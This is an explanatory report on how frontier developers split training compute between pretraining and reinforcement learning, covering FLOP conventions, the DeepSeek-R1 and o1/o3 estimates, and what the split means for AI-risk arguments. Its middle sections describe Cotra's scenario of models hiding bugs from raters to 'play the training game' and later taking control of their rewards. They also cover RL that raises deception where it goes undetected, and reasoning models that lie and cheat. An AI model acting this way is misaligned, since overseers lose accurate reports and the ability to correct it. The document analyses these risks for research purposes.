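# How much compute frontier AI developers spend on reinforcement learning, and what it means for arguments about AI risk

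## Pretraining, reinforcement learning and how their compute is counted

Developers begin training a large language model with pretraining, which teaches it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. Later they use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Researchers usually measure the computing power used in both stages in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that a chip carries out. How that computing power is divided between the stages matters to several arguments about AI risk. Some reasons for thinking current models are fairly safe depend on RL being a small addition to a model that mostly imitates human text, and some reasons for expecting danger later assume that the amount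 of RL will grow substantially.

Outsiders don't know how the training compute of the leading closed models is split between pretraining and reinforcement learning. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 disclosure indicators and found that training compute was among the topics on which they were most opaque. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the index changed its indicators and added companies between the two years. AI21 Labs gave a compute figure in 2024 (6 × 10²³ FLOP) and none in 2025. xAI, which made a rare public claim about Grok 4's RL compute in July 2025, scored 14, the joint lowest. Nine of the indicators concern compute, but going by their one-line definitions, none covers how the total divides between stages, so a company could probably satisfy all nine without disclosing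 the split.

Outsiders can estimate a model's training compute if they know its size and how much text it processed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive systems. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI compute, has described public information about the RL that produces "reasoning" models as sparse. Most numbers in this field are therefore estimates, and careful people can get different ones from the same facts by counting compute differently.

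### The stages of training

Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but is not yet very good at following instructions. Some developers then do continued pretraining, which trains the base model on more text, often specialised, with the same next-token objective and no rewards.

Post-training is the training that follows pretraining. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a talk by Lambert (2026), divides it into three methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce chosen example answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains it with a score that stands in for human preferences. OpenAI used both methods for InstructGPT, the March 2022 model that set the pattern. OpenAI first applied supervised fine-tuning, using answers written by people. People then compared the model's outputs, a second network called a reward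 model learned to predict their preferences, and RL trained the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly. The third method, RL with verifiable rewards, is used where a program can check the result, such as whether the answer to a sum is right or software passes its tests. A score based only on the final result of an attempt is called an outcome reward.

Suppose a model has to find the remainder when 7¹⁰⁰ is divided by 13 (the answer is 9). It makes eight separate attempts, called episodes or rollouts, each with its own chain of thought (the text in which it reasons before it answers). A program then checks only the final number in each attempt, and gives a score of 1 to the two that end in 9 and 0 to the other six.

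The training program then uses those scores to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm that DeepSeek introduced, the program first subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation. Here the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The program then adjusts the parameters so that every token of the correct attempts becomes somewhat more likely and every token of the wrong ones somewhat less likely. A correct attempt that reached 9 through two slips that cancelled out gets the same credit as one with no mistakes. Many versions also penalise the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution of outputs has moved from the starting model's.

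The process then repeats on other problems. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models this way on chess puzzles. Each step used 256 puzzles with eight attempts at each, and training ran for 1,000 to 5,000 steps. An environment consists of a problem, the means of attempting it and the procedure that scores the attempt. For a coding task, the environment might contain a software project, a command line and a set of tests, and the model may act, read the result and act again hundreds of times before it gets one score.

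### Counting operations

The standard formulas for counting compute use N, the number of active parameters. These are the parameters a model uses to process any one token, and in many large models they are only part of the total. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* gives DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1, 671 billion parameters in total and 37 billion active per token. A forward pass, which runs a token through the model, takes about 2N FLOP, one multiplication and one addition per active parameter. A backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about 4N FLOP more. Pretraining does both for every token, so pretraining on T tokens takes about 6NT FLOP.

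RL processes each token twice. According to *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026), one piece of software generates the attempt, using 2N FLOP per token, where N is the model's parameter count, and another then runs forward and backward passes over it to update the model, using 6N. The total is 8N per token, a third more than in pretraining.

Some researchers count further passes. Shen and colleagues add 2N for running each attempt through a frozen reference copy of the model, which the KL penalty requires, for a total of 10N. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) also uses 10N, rising to 12N if the software makes a separate pass to recover the probabilities the model gave its tokens before the update. Epoch AI's essay on R1 uses 8N, counting 4 FLOP per parameter for generating each token and 4 for the backward pass, because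 DeepSeek-V3's attention mechanism (the part of a model that looks back over earlier text) is unusually compute-intensive. For Microsoft's small Phi-4-reasoning model, Epoch AI used 6N. These conventions differ by a factor of two at most, which is tolerable when the amounts of RL being compared may differ by factors of ten or more.

The larger errors come from what the 8N rule leaves out. First, it assumes that the model trains on every token it generates. If all eight attempts at the maths problem had succeeded, or all had failed, every weight would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the group, though generating it would have taken just as much compute. The training program in *Divergent Paths* (2026), a study of agents built on a model with 8 billion parameters, drops such groups. In the study's baseline runs, generation took 89% of the FLOP and training 11%, whereas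 the 8N rule implies 25% and 75%. At those shares, only about four tokens went through the update for every 100 that went through the model during generation. Multiplying a run's generation tokens by 8N would therefore overstate its compute by a factor of about three and a half, while multiplying only the tokens that reached the update would understate it by a factor of nearly seven.

Harder problems waste more compute because the model needs more attempts to solve them. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) counts 2N FLOPs for each sampled token and 6N for each token in the update. When the model needs R attempts to produce one correct solution, the paper counts 2RN per token for sampling. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred tries, finding a correct solution takes 200N per token and learning from it takes 6N.

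Part of the lopsided split in *Divergent Paths* comes from tokens that the model reads but does not write, because the paper's generation figure includes prompts and other input. A coding agent, for example, may read long files and error messages. Each of those tokens requires a forward pass, but a count of "tokens generated" leaves them out. Developers commonly exclude such tokens from the training objective because the model did not choose them, as Shen and colleagues do with the opponent's chess moves during fine-tuning. This exclusion saves almost no computation, because the model still has to process the opponent's move to learn its own reply.

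Scoring can also use compute. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* uses other language models as judges, calling them twice for some responses, and leaves these calls out of its FLOP total. Lambert thinks that language models acting as graders, long contexts that fill the chips' memory, and monitoring of chains of thought are a large part of why RL at the leading companies uses far more compute than smaller runs would suggest. According to OpenAI, the monitoring adds about 20% to the inference it covers. Lambert also cites a production run at Microsoft AI in which the median maths or science attempt took 7 minutes and a single turn, while the median software engineering attempt took 93 minutes and 249 turns.

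### From operations to chip-hours and money

A hypothetical model makes the units easier to compare. It has 100 billion active parameters and is trained on 10 trillion tokens in pretraining and 1 trillion in RL. Pretraining takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and RL takes 8 × 10¹¹ × 10¹², or 8 × 10²³ FLOP. The RL-to-pretraining ratio is therefore about 13% in FLOP, while RL's share of the two stages together is 12%. Reports often switch between the ratio and the share, and the gap between them widens as RL grows. These figures assume that each RL token is generated once and trained on once. If the trillion counted only the tokens used in the update, and the run discarded as large a share of its generated tokens as the one in *Divergent Paths*, the ratio would be about 91%.

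Chips never run at their peak speed, and the fraction of it they reach, called utilisation, is lower in RL than in pretraining. In pretraining, the chip processes long stretches of known text in parallel. RL involves a lot of generation because, as SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* explains, the model writes several answers to each question. The model generates text one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to fetch the parameters from memory but does relatively little arithmetic with them.

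Suppose the invented model's pretraining runs at 30% utilisation and its RL at 10%, on chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Pretraining then takes about 5.6 million chip-hours and RL about 2.2 million. For the same training, RL is 13% of pretraining measured in FLOP but 40% measured in chip-hours. The 10% utilisation is an average over generating outputs and updating the model. If updates also run at 30%, generation must run at about 3%, so it accounts for three quarters of RL's chip-hours but only a quarter of its arithmetic.

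| FLOP per RL token | Passes counted | RL-to-pretraining ratio in FLOP | Ratio in chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6N | Update only | 10% | 30% |
| 8N | Generation and update | 13% | 40% |
| 10N | Generation, update and reference model | 17% | 50% |
| 12N | Generation, update, reference model and a separate pass for the old probabilities | 20% | 60% |

At $2 per chip-hour, the pretraining would cost about $11 million and the RL about $4.4 million. The ratio of RL to pretraining is the same in dollars as in chip-hours if both stages use chips at the same price. The dollar ratio would be lower if the developer ran the RL generation on older, cheaper hardware.

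Shen and colleagues prefer FLOP for studying how to divide a budget, because wall-clock time also depends on how well engineers have tuned each stage, but they grant that time is the better guide to actual cost. That seems right. For the risk debate, it suggests as a rule of thumb that FLOP better reflects how much processing went into changing the model, while chip-hours and money better reflect how much a company is committing to RL. Even FLOP is an inexact measure of that processing, because of discarded attempts.

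*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an Epoch AI newsletter of March 2026, assumes that developers get utilisation of 15% to 35% in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. For RL, its main text gives 5% to 20%, but its appendix gives 1% to 10%, the 10th and 90th percentiles of the distribution that Denain and Wu sampled from. At the geometric middle of each range, RL in the invented example would take about 31% as many chip-hours as pretraining on the main text's figures and about 97% as many on the appendix's. Both RL ranges are assumptions that Denain and Wu chose for runs on the H800, a chip that matches the H100 except for its weaker memory and interconnect. Epoch AI's essay on R1 put utilisation in DeepSeek-V3's pretraining at about 23%, and it dismissed as unrealistic the roughly 5% at which R1's RL would have taken as many chip-hours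 as its pretraining.

### What to divide by

The comparison so far has been between two parts of the final training run, which produces the released model. Companies spend most of their research compute on other work. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 9.6% of research and development (R&D) compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese developers that published their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Over periods of about a year, MiniMax spent $141 million and Z.ai spent $216 million, compared with roughly $5 billion at OpenAI. To estimate the cost of the final runs, Denain and Wu divided each model's estimated FLOP by the chips' peak speed times utilisation to get chip-hours, then multiplied by a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour.

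The estimates have wide error bars. A single video model, Hailuo 02, makes up about 40% of MiniMax's final-run total, and without it final runs' share of the company's spending drops to around 12%. The figures also measure spending rather than FLOP. Failed jobs and debugging leave chips idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so final runs' share of FLOP would probably be higher. Still, in all three estimates, most of the money went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research.

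RL's share of the final run doesn't show how much of a company's R&D compute goes to RL. In the invented example, RL takes 29% of the final run's chip-hours. If that run were 9.6% of the company's R&D compute, as at OpenAI in 2024, its RL would be less than 3% of R&D compute. The company might use ten times that amount on RL experiments, or hardly any, and the final run's figures would be the same. A percentage "of compute" for RL therefore means little unless the reader knows whether it is a percentage of pretraining, the final run, all R&D, or everything the company runs, including the service it sells to customers.

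Synthetic data, which is text that existing models write for training new ones, blurs the line between training stages. Epoch AI points out that Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron learned from reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, which makes it unclear what should count as reasoning training. DeepSeek-R1 gained the skill through RL, writing out the reasoning was inference, and training Llama-Nemotron on it was supervised fine-tuning. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, EU guidelines of July 2025 tell providers to include synthetic data generation in training compute, and let them calculate the total from either hardware use or the model's architecture. A total that includes synthetic data generation can be well above 6NT even for a model trained without RL.

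Developers also mix the stages on purpose. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) describes runs that keep training the model on ordinary next-token text during RL, and counts 6N for each of those tokens and 8N for each RL token. This works when the researchers have logged the two kinds of token separately. Lambert describes a harder case, a recipe that several developers adopted in 2026. They train a number of specialist models, each with its own RL, and then distil them into the one model they release. Counting only the last step gives a much lower figure for RL compute than counting the specialists' training, even though the released model is the same.

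## Up to 2024: a small final stage and the risk arguments built on it

OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) reports the compute used to train InstructGPT. Pretraining the 175-billion-parameter base model, GPT-3, took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, supervised fine-tuning took 4.9, and the RLHF run took 60. (One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.) RLHF therefore used about 1.6% as many FLOP as pretraining.

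Even that figure probably overstates the RL, because OpenAI mixed ordinary next-token training on pretraining text into the RLHF run. It did this because RL alone had made the model worse at some standard language tests. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) gives an outside estimate of only about 0.2% of pretraining compute for the preference-based stage, with 256,000 RL episodes. If every episode had filled a 2,048-token context, the run would have covered about 520 million tokens, which at 8N FLOP per token is 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 0.2% of GPT-3's 3.1 × 10²³. The mixed-in text could account for the difference between this estimate and the higher figure, since about 4 billion tokens of it would be enough.

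The effect on the model's behaviour was still large. Evaluators hired by OpenAI preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the full-sized GPT-3. InstructGPT also became better at following instructions in other languages and answering questions about code, although its fine-tuning data contained very little of either. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that making a model more aligned cost little compared with pretraining.

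OpenAI didn't publish a comparable split for GPT-4, and it withheld the model's training compute from its March 2023 technical report. The common belief that RLHF compute stayed small until 2024 therefore depends a good deal on InstructGPT and on informal accounts by people in the field.

The best-known image of RL as a small addition predates all of these models. Yann LeCun of Facebook compared intelligence to a cake at the 2016 NIPS conference, according to Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0*, with unsupervised learning as the bulk of the cake, supervised learning as the icing and RL as the cherry. Pretraining on text belongs with unsupervised learning, because the model predicts one part of its data from another and needs no human labels.

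LeCun's cake analogy compared amounts of information, though people now often cite it as though it were about compute. He argued that a large network needs a lot of information to train on, and that an occasional reward supplies very little. His slides from January 2017, *A Path to AI*, give RL "a few bits for some samples", supervised learning 10 to 10,000 bits per sample and unsupervised learning millions. The figure for unsupervised learning doesn't carry over to text, because his example was predicting future frames of video, and he warned that those bits were unreliable.

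### The reassuring argument

In late 2023, Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose published the essay "AI is easy to control". They put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%, a figure that Byrnes (2023) quotes in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, where he explains why he is much more pessimistic. One of their arguments is that developers can inspect and alter every parameter of a neural network, which nobody can do with a human brain. This would be true of almost any network trained by gradient descent (the usual method of adjusting parameters step by step), regardless of how much RL was used. Another argument is that human values are easy to instil because a model learns them early from text that people wrote. This argument depends more on the amount of RL, since heavy RL later in training might overwrite what the model learned from the text.

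Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives a fuller account of why models trained on text seem fairly safe in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025). He is an unlikely ally, because he expects the AI that comes after language models to be extremely dangerous. Put together from these two essays, the argument runs:

1. A language model gets nearly all of its capabilities and concepts from pretraining on text written by people.
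2. Human motives and moral judgements come along with the capabilities, and people who behave decently in that text are mostly not hiding a plot.
3. RL makes some of the patterns already in the base model more common and others less common, and adds little that is new.
4. An adjustment of that sort is unlikely to produce goals alien to the text, or a habit of planning ruthlessly for reward.
5. So the finished model is unlikely to have such goals or to plan in that way.

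Byrnes's case for the first premise is based on an odd feature of pretraining, which is that it turns observations directly into behaviour. When the next letter in the training text is "a", the model learns to output "a" in that context. A person who watches a friend skateboard, by contrast, may take it up, but only if they want to, and seeing someone they despise do it may put them off. A base model needs no such motive to imitate, so it can reproduce kind behaviour without having learned that kindness brings benefits.

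Byrnes also gives an example with invented numbers, in which a user asks for a difficult proof. A network with random parameters might produce a correct one with probability 10⁻⁵⁰. After pretraining the probability might be 0.1%, after RLHF 1%, and after RL with verifiable rewards 30%. Byrnes attributes about 99% of competent behaviour to imitation, but his numbers put it closer to 95% if we count doublings of probability. Pretraining supplies about 156 of the 164 doublings, and RL supplies the other 8. Those last 8 would still account for most of the improvement a user notices, because they take the model from almost always failing to succeeding about a third of the time.

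The second premise looks weaker. Byrnes himself points out that much of the training text is fiction or raw data, and that a model may generalise from it in ways that no person would. His examples are jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) and the death threats made by Microsoft's Bing chatbot. A more basic problem is that deception is also a human concept. *Success without dignity*, an essay on how AI development might avoid disaster, suggests that pretraining could give a model both the concept of doing what its supervisor hopes for and the concept of fooling the supervisor into thinking it did well. It adds that even basic auditing might make this deception hard to get away with, at least for a model of roughly human ability. That may be right, but then auditing explains much of the model's good behaviour, and the origin of its concepts explains less than the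 argument assumes.

The amount of RL matters for the fourth premise. If RL only changes how often existing patterns appear, a dangerous pattern can become common only if it is already in the base model and RL reinforces it strongly enough. People who worry about RL think both conditions could well be met.

### The worried argument

Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, considers a training method she calls human feedback on diverse tasks. A company trains one powerful network on many tasks at once, such as software development, novel-writing and game play, and rewards it according to human ratings and other measures of performance. Cotra thought AI capable of transforming science and technology could plausibly arrive within 15 to 30 years, and that this method was the most straightforward way to build it.

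Cotra is worried because raters can only score what they notice. If a model hides a bug in its code and the rater misses it, the model gets a higher score than if it had pointed the bug out, and the update makes that sort of concealment more likely. In every such case, a model that was always honest would get less reward than one that worked out what the raters would score highly and produced it. She calls the second approach "playing the training game" and argues that training will favour it once a model understands how people are training and testing it.

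Such a model would do very well in ordinary tests, because good behaviour usually scores well. It would become dangerous later, if it had the chance to take control of its own rewards or of the people who give them. Its developers could learn very little about what it would do then from its good behaviour under supervision. Cotra's conclusion is conditional on developers taking no special precautions, as her title indicates.

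InstructGPT shows a very mild form of the first step. It hedged too much, sometimes giving several possible answers to a question that had one fairly clear answer. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly because they had told raters to reward humility about what one knows, so the raters tended to favour answers that hedged, and the reward model learned that preference. The example shows that even a small RL stage can teach a model to produce what raters like instead of what the developers wanted, although the hedging was not deception.

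Byrnes's essay explains why current models seem nice and why he expects this to change. He divides a base model's behaviour into three parts: niceness that lasts when circumstances change, niceness that lasts only until there is something to gain by betrayal, and behaviour that is incoherent or bad-tempered. RLHF rewards niceness, so it removes much of the incoherence and bad temper. But raters can't tell the two kinds of niceness apart, so RLHF increases both and leaves the ratio between them as it was after pretraining. Byrnes thinks that ratio is favourable.

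RL with verifiable rewards selects for competence, however the model achieves it. Byrnes thinks this makes treachery more common relative to the other two kinds of behaviour. His evidence at the time was fairly thin: a general argument about what RL rewards, and reports from heavy users that the newer reasoning models lied and cheated more than their predecessors. He also accepted that some of the cheating came from faulty environments, which developers could fix. The 2025 and 2026 experiments on whether more RL makes models more dangerous, discussed later in this report, provide better evidence.

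A central disagreement between the two camps is whether training would tend to remove a hidden motive. Pope and Belrose argue that it would, because gradient descent alters the parameters directly. If part of a network is used for secret plotting, training will tend to repurpose that part for something that improves performance. Those who worry about hidden motives reply that an update depends on the model's outputs and how they score, so training wouldn't select against plotting that never makes a training output worse. On Cotra's account, the model's attention to what its raters want improves its scores, so training would strengthen the same processing that Pope and Belrose expect it to remove.

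The other key disagreement is about how much RL future systems will need. Byrnes doubts that language models will ever reach human-level general intelligence. If they do, he expects RL to determine far more of their behaviour and pretraining far less, which would remove the main reason for thinking today's models are fairly safe. The small RL stage of InstructGPT is hardly evidence for this forecast. But Byrnes and the optimists agree that a model is safer if its behaviour comes mostly from imitation rather than from reward. Cotra's argument depends less on the proportions of pretraining and RL. It requires a model capable enough to play the training game, and enough mis-scored episodes that playing it earns more reward.

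### Compute, information and movement

When people describe RL as a thin layer on top of pretraining, they may mean that it uses little compute (as in InstructGPT's 1.6% figure), that its rewards carry little information (as in LeCun's cake analogy), or that it changes the pretrained model only slightly.

InstructGPT had little of that too. Its raters ranked between four and nine outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. A strict ranking of nine outputs carries at most 18.5 bits, so all the rankings together carried at most about 610,000 bits, or 76 kilobytes. The information that an algorithm gets out of an attempt isn't fixed, however. Peng, who wrote the article about the cake, describes a reply by the robotics researcher Pieter Abbeel, who pointed to a technique that learns from failures by treating whatever happened as though it had been the goal. (The later argument that outcome rewards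 carry too little information to scale well is a matter of bits per episode.)

Byrnes has all three in mind when he calls RLHF "a gentle thumb on the scale". He mentions its small compute, counts what it adds in bits, and notes that developers sometimes use a KL penalty to keep the model near its starting point. Only the penalty directly limits how far the model moves from that point, and its effect can be calculated exactly.

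For a prompt x, let π₀(y|x) be the probability that the starting model gives output y, let π(y|x) be the same probability for the model in training, and let r(x,y) be the reward. Training with a penalty of strength β tries to maximise

J(π) = E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π‖π₀)

Here E is the average over outputs drawn from π, and KL(π‖π₀) is the average of log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x) over the same outputs. Now define a new distribution:

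π\*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x,y) = β log π\*(y|x) − β log π₀(y|x) + β log Z(x). Putting this into the first formula cancels the terms in π₀, which leaves

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π‖π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is π\*, which is proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β). (A policy is a model considered as a way of choosing outputs.)

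Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) derive this result, leaving out the prompt, in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They treat the starting model as a prior belief about which outputs are good and the reward as evidence, so training updates the prior on that evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same result for agents that act over many steps, with the whole sequence of steps in place of a single output.

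This looks like a precise version of the third premise, since every output keeps its original probability multiplied by a factor that depends on its reward. But that factor can be large. If the starting model shows a behaviour once in a million times, and the behaviour's reward exceeds that of every alternative by the same amount, Δ, then training to the optimum multiplies its odds by exp(Δ/β). To reach even odds, exp(Δ/β) has to be about a million, so Δ has to be about ln(1,000,000) × β, or 13.8β.

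Whether 13.8β is a lot depends on β. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and the rare behaviour is the only way to be correct. At the optimum, the behaviour would appear about once in 6,700 attempts with β = 0.2 and in about 2% of attempts with β = 0.1. Halving the penalty again, to β = 0.05, would raise that to 99.8%. When the behaviour appears in half of attempts, the KL divergence from the starting model is only about 9 bits, so a small KL divergence can accompany a very large change in what the model does.

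The formula describes the result of perfect optimisation, which actual training may never reach. RL can only reward behaviour the model tries. A one-in-a-million behaviour would appear in fewer than a quarter of runs with 256,000 episodes, the number used to train InstructGPT. This is a better reason for reassurance than the penalty, at least in short runs. It weakens as runs get longer, or if training on more common behaviours makes the rare one more likely. For example, a model that learns to flatter its raters in small ways might become more likely to try something worse.

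OpenAI penalized InstructGPT for diverging from the supervised fine-tuned model, so the penalty did not limit how far supervised fine-tuning had already moved it from GPT-3.

### Weaker penalties, and why the three claims come apart

Without a penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring outputs, however unlikely they were under the original model. Korbak and colleagues show that this would happen even if the reward matched human preferences perfectly, because the reward alone does not favor varied outputs. They consider this defect serious enough to question whether RL is the right framework for fine-tuning language models.

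Several later recipes for training reasoning models nevertheless dropped the penalty. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) left it out of *DAPO*, a widely used open recipe, because they saw no need to hold a model near its starting point while it learned to write long chains of thought. Mistral did the same for its Magistral models that year. The formula no longer gives a reason to expect models trained this way to stay close to their base models.

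Dropping the penalty may matter less in practice than in theory. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a given distance. For the same distance moved, a penalty increased the reward the model earned from the reward model, but not the true reward that the reward model stood in for. PPO, a common RL algorithm that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, also limits how far the model moves in each update. But many small updates can still move the model a long way, so the length of the run matters much more without a penalty. Stopping early isn't an attractive safeguard for a developer that wants to scale up RL.

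None of the three claims about a thin layer implies either of the others. A few simple cases are enough to show it.

| Training run | Compute | Information used from rewards | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few thousand short attempts, with a reward for answering in French and no KL penalty | Little | Little | Large |
| Millions of attempts at problems the model never solves | Much | None | None |
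| A long run with detailed scores and a strong KL penalty | Much | Much | Small |
| A short run with a separate score for every step | Little | Much | Depends on the penalty |

In the French case, suppose the base model answers in French 1% of the time. With groups of eight attempts, about one group in thirteen would contain a French answer for training to reinforce, and a short run would probably be enough to make the model answer mostly in French. Nearly every answer would then be different, even though the rewards had conveyed only one simple preference.

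GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, and the unsolved problems are an extreme case of this. Using a lot of compute on RL therefore doesn't necessarily change the model much.

Suppose the long run with detailed scores has rewards between 0 and 1 and a β of 1. At the optimum, the odds between any two outputs can change by a factor of at most 2.7, however much information the scores contain. The short run could yield up to a million bits if it has 1,000 attempts with a pass or fail for each of 1,000 steps. Matching that with a single pass or fail at the end of each attempt would take at least a million attempts, and a thousand times the generation compute if the attempts are equally long.

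So the small compute share of RL in InstructGPT, and perhaps in later models up to 2024, only indirectly supports the reassuring argument. That argument depends on RL having changed the model little in the respects that matter for safety, and a measure of average change can miss those. For example, one prompt in 10,000 might give a model a real chance to deceive its developers without getting caught, and RL might raise the probability of deception on those prompts from one in a million to nearly one. The KL divergence would be about 20 bits on each of those prompts but only 0.002 bits averaged over all prompts, which nobody would notice. A KL penalty would resist the change on those prompts as strongly as on any others, but only if such prompts came up in training.

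## 2024 to mid-2025: the first estimates, from o1 and DeepSeek-R1 to o3

In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model that writes a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American high-school mathematics exam, with one attempt at each. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, solved 12%. OpenAI attributed the improvement to large-scale RL and published a chart of o1's AIME accuracy against training compute. Accuracy rose fairly steadily on a logarithmic compute axis, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying compute by roughly the same factor.

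OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, four months after the full version of o1, and showed a similar chart with both models on it. The final version of o3 used ten times as much training compute as o1. OpenAI gave no absolute amounts, and its presenters didn't explain what the compute axis included.

Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, argued that the axis almost certainly showed RL compute alone. The earliest version of o1 on the chart had about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scored around 25% on AIME. If the axis showed total compute and o3 had used 10²⁶ FLOP, about the size of the largest training runs of the time, that early o1 would have used 10²² FLOP, about 3% of GPT-3's training compute, yet scored twice as high as GPT-4o on competition mathematics. OpenAI would also have had to train many versions of o1 without most of their pretraining, which would be strange.

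OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* supports You's reading. It describes retracing the scaling path "this time in RL" and adding another order of magnitude of training compute.

To work out o3's ratio of RL to pretraining compute from the tenfold increase, we also need to know o1's ratio. Assuming similar base models, if o1's RL used 1% as many FLOP as its pretraining, o3's used about 10%. If o1's RL used 20%, o3's used about twice as many FLOP as its pretraining. Outsiders therefore needed an estimate for a model like o1, and DeepSeek-R1 was the best candidate.

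### Epoch's estimate for DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 with a paper that described its training in some detail. R1's benchmark scores were close to o1's. DeepSeek had first applied RL directly to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, to produce R1-Zero. It then fine-tuned the original base model on examples that included cleaned-up R1-Zero outputs, and did more RL to produce R1.

Ege Erdil of Epoch AI estimated the compute for the R1-Zero run. He read the number of training steps (about 8,000) and the average length of an attempt (about 4,000 tokens) from graphs in the paper. The paper didn't give the number of questions per step or attempts per question, so he took 1,024 and 64 from DeepSeek's earlier work. The calculation is:

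8,000 steps × 1,024 questions × 64 attempts × 4,000 tokens ≈ 2.1 × 10¹² tokens

2.1 × 10¹² tokens × 37 × 10⁹ active parameters × 8 ≈ 6 × 10²³ FLOP

DeepSeek-V3's pretraining used 14.8 trillion tokens, which at 6N FLOP per token is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. R1-Zero's RL would therefore have used nearly 20% as many FLOP as pretraining. Assuming that both ran at similar utilisation, Erdil estimated that the RL run cost about $1 million, compared with $5.3 million for pretraining.

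He called the number of questions per step his biggest source of uncertainty, and thought the true figure might well be half as large. The second round of RL might have cost as much as the first, which would raise the total. He settled on $1 million for everything after pretraining, and thought this was about equally likely to be too high or too low.

Erdil also checked whether such a run was feasible. The attempts within a step can run in parallel, but the steps must run in order, so the run needed about 32 million tokens in sequence. That would take 7 or 8 days at 50 tokens per second, the speed at which DeepSeek served R1 to customers. At DeepSeek's discounted price for V3, 2 trillion output tokens would have sold for $600,000, roughly in line with his cost estimate. These checks suggested the run was practical, but a run with a hundredth as many attempts per step would also have passed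 them.

### What DeepSeek disclosed later

The run was in fact about that small. In the version of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that *Nature* published in September 2025, Guo, Yang and colleagues report 32 questions per step and 16 attempts per question. That makes 512 attempts per step, whereas Erdil had assumed 65,536. Training lasted 10,400 steps, so R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts in total, compared with the 524 million that Erdil's figures imply.

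With his average of 4,000 tokens per attempt, R1-Zero's RL would have used about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.2% of pretraining compute. The true average was probably higher, because attempts became much longer late in the run. An average of 10,000 tokens would raise the ratio to about 0.5%. DeepSeek capped attempts at 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 and at 65,536 after that. Even if every attempt had reached the cap, the ratio would be just under 2% by the 8N rule. Attention takes more compute on very long texts, which would raise that figure somewhat.

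The paper's supplementary information gives the time on chips, which DeepSeek had not published in January:

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

Erdil calculates that V3's pretraining took about 2.66 million H800-hours. The R1-Zero run therefore took 3.8% as many chip-hours as pretraining, and the whole R1 project took 5.5%. The new US$294,000 figure, reported in CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*, covers only what DeepSeek did after pretraining. It excludes the roughly $6 million spent on the base model, as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* points out. It also excludes DeepSeek's preparatory experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model.

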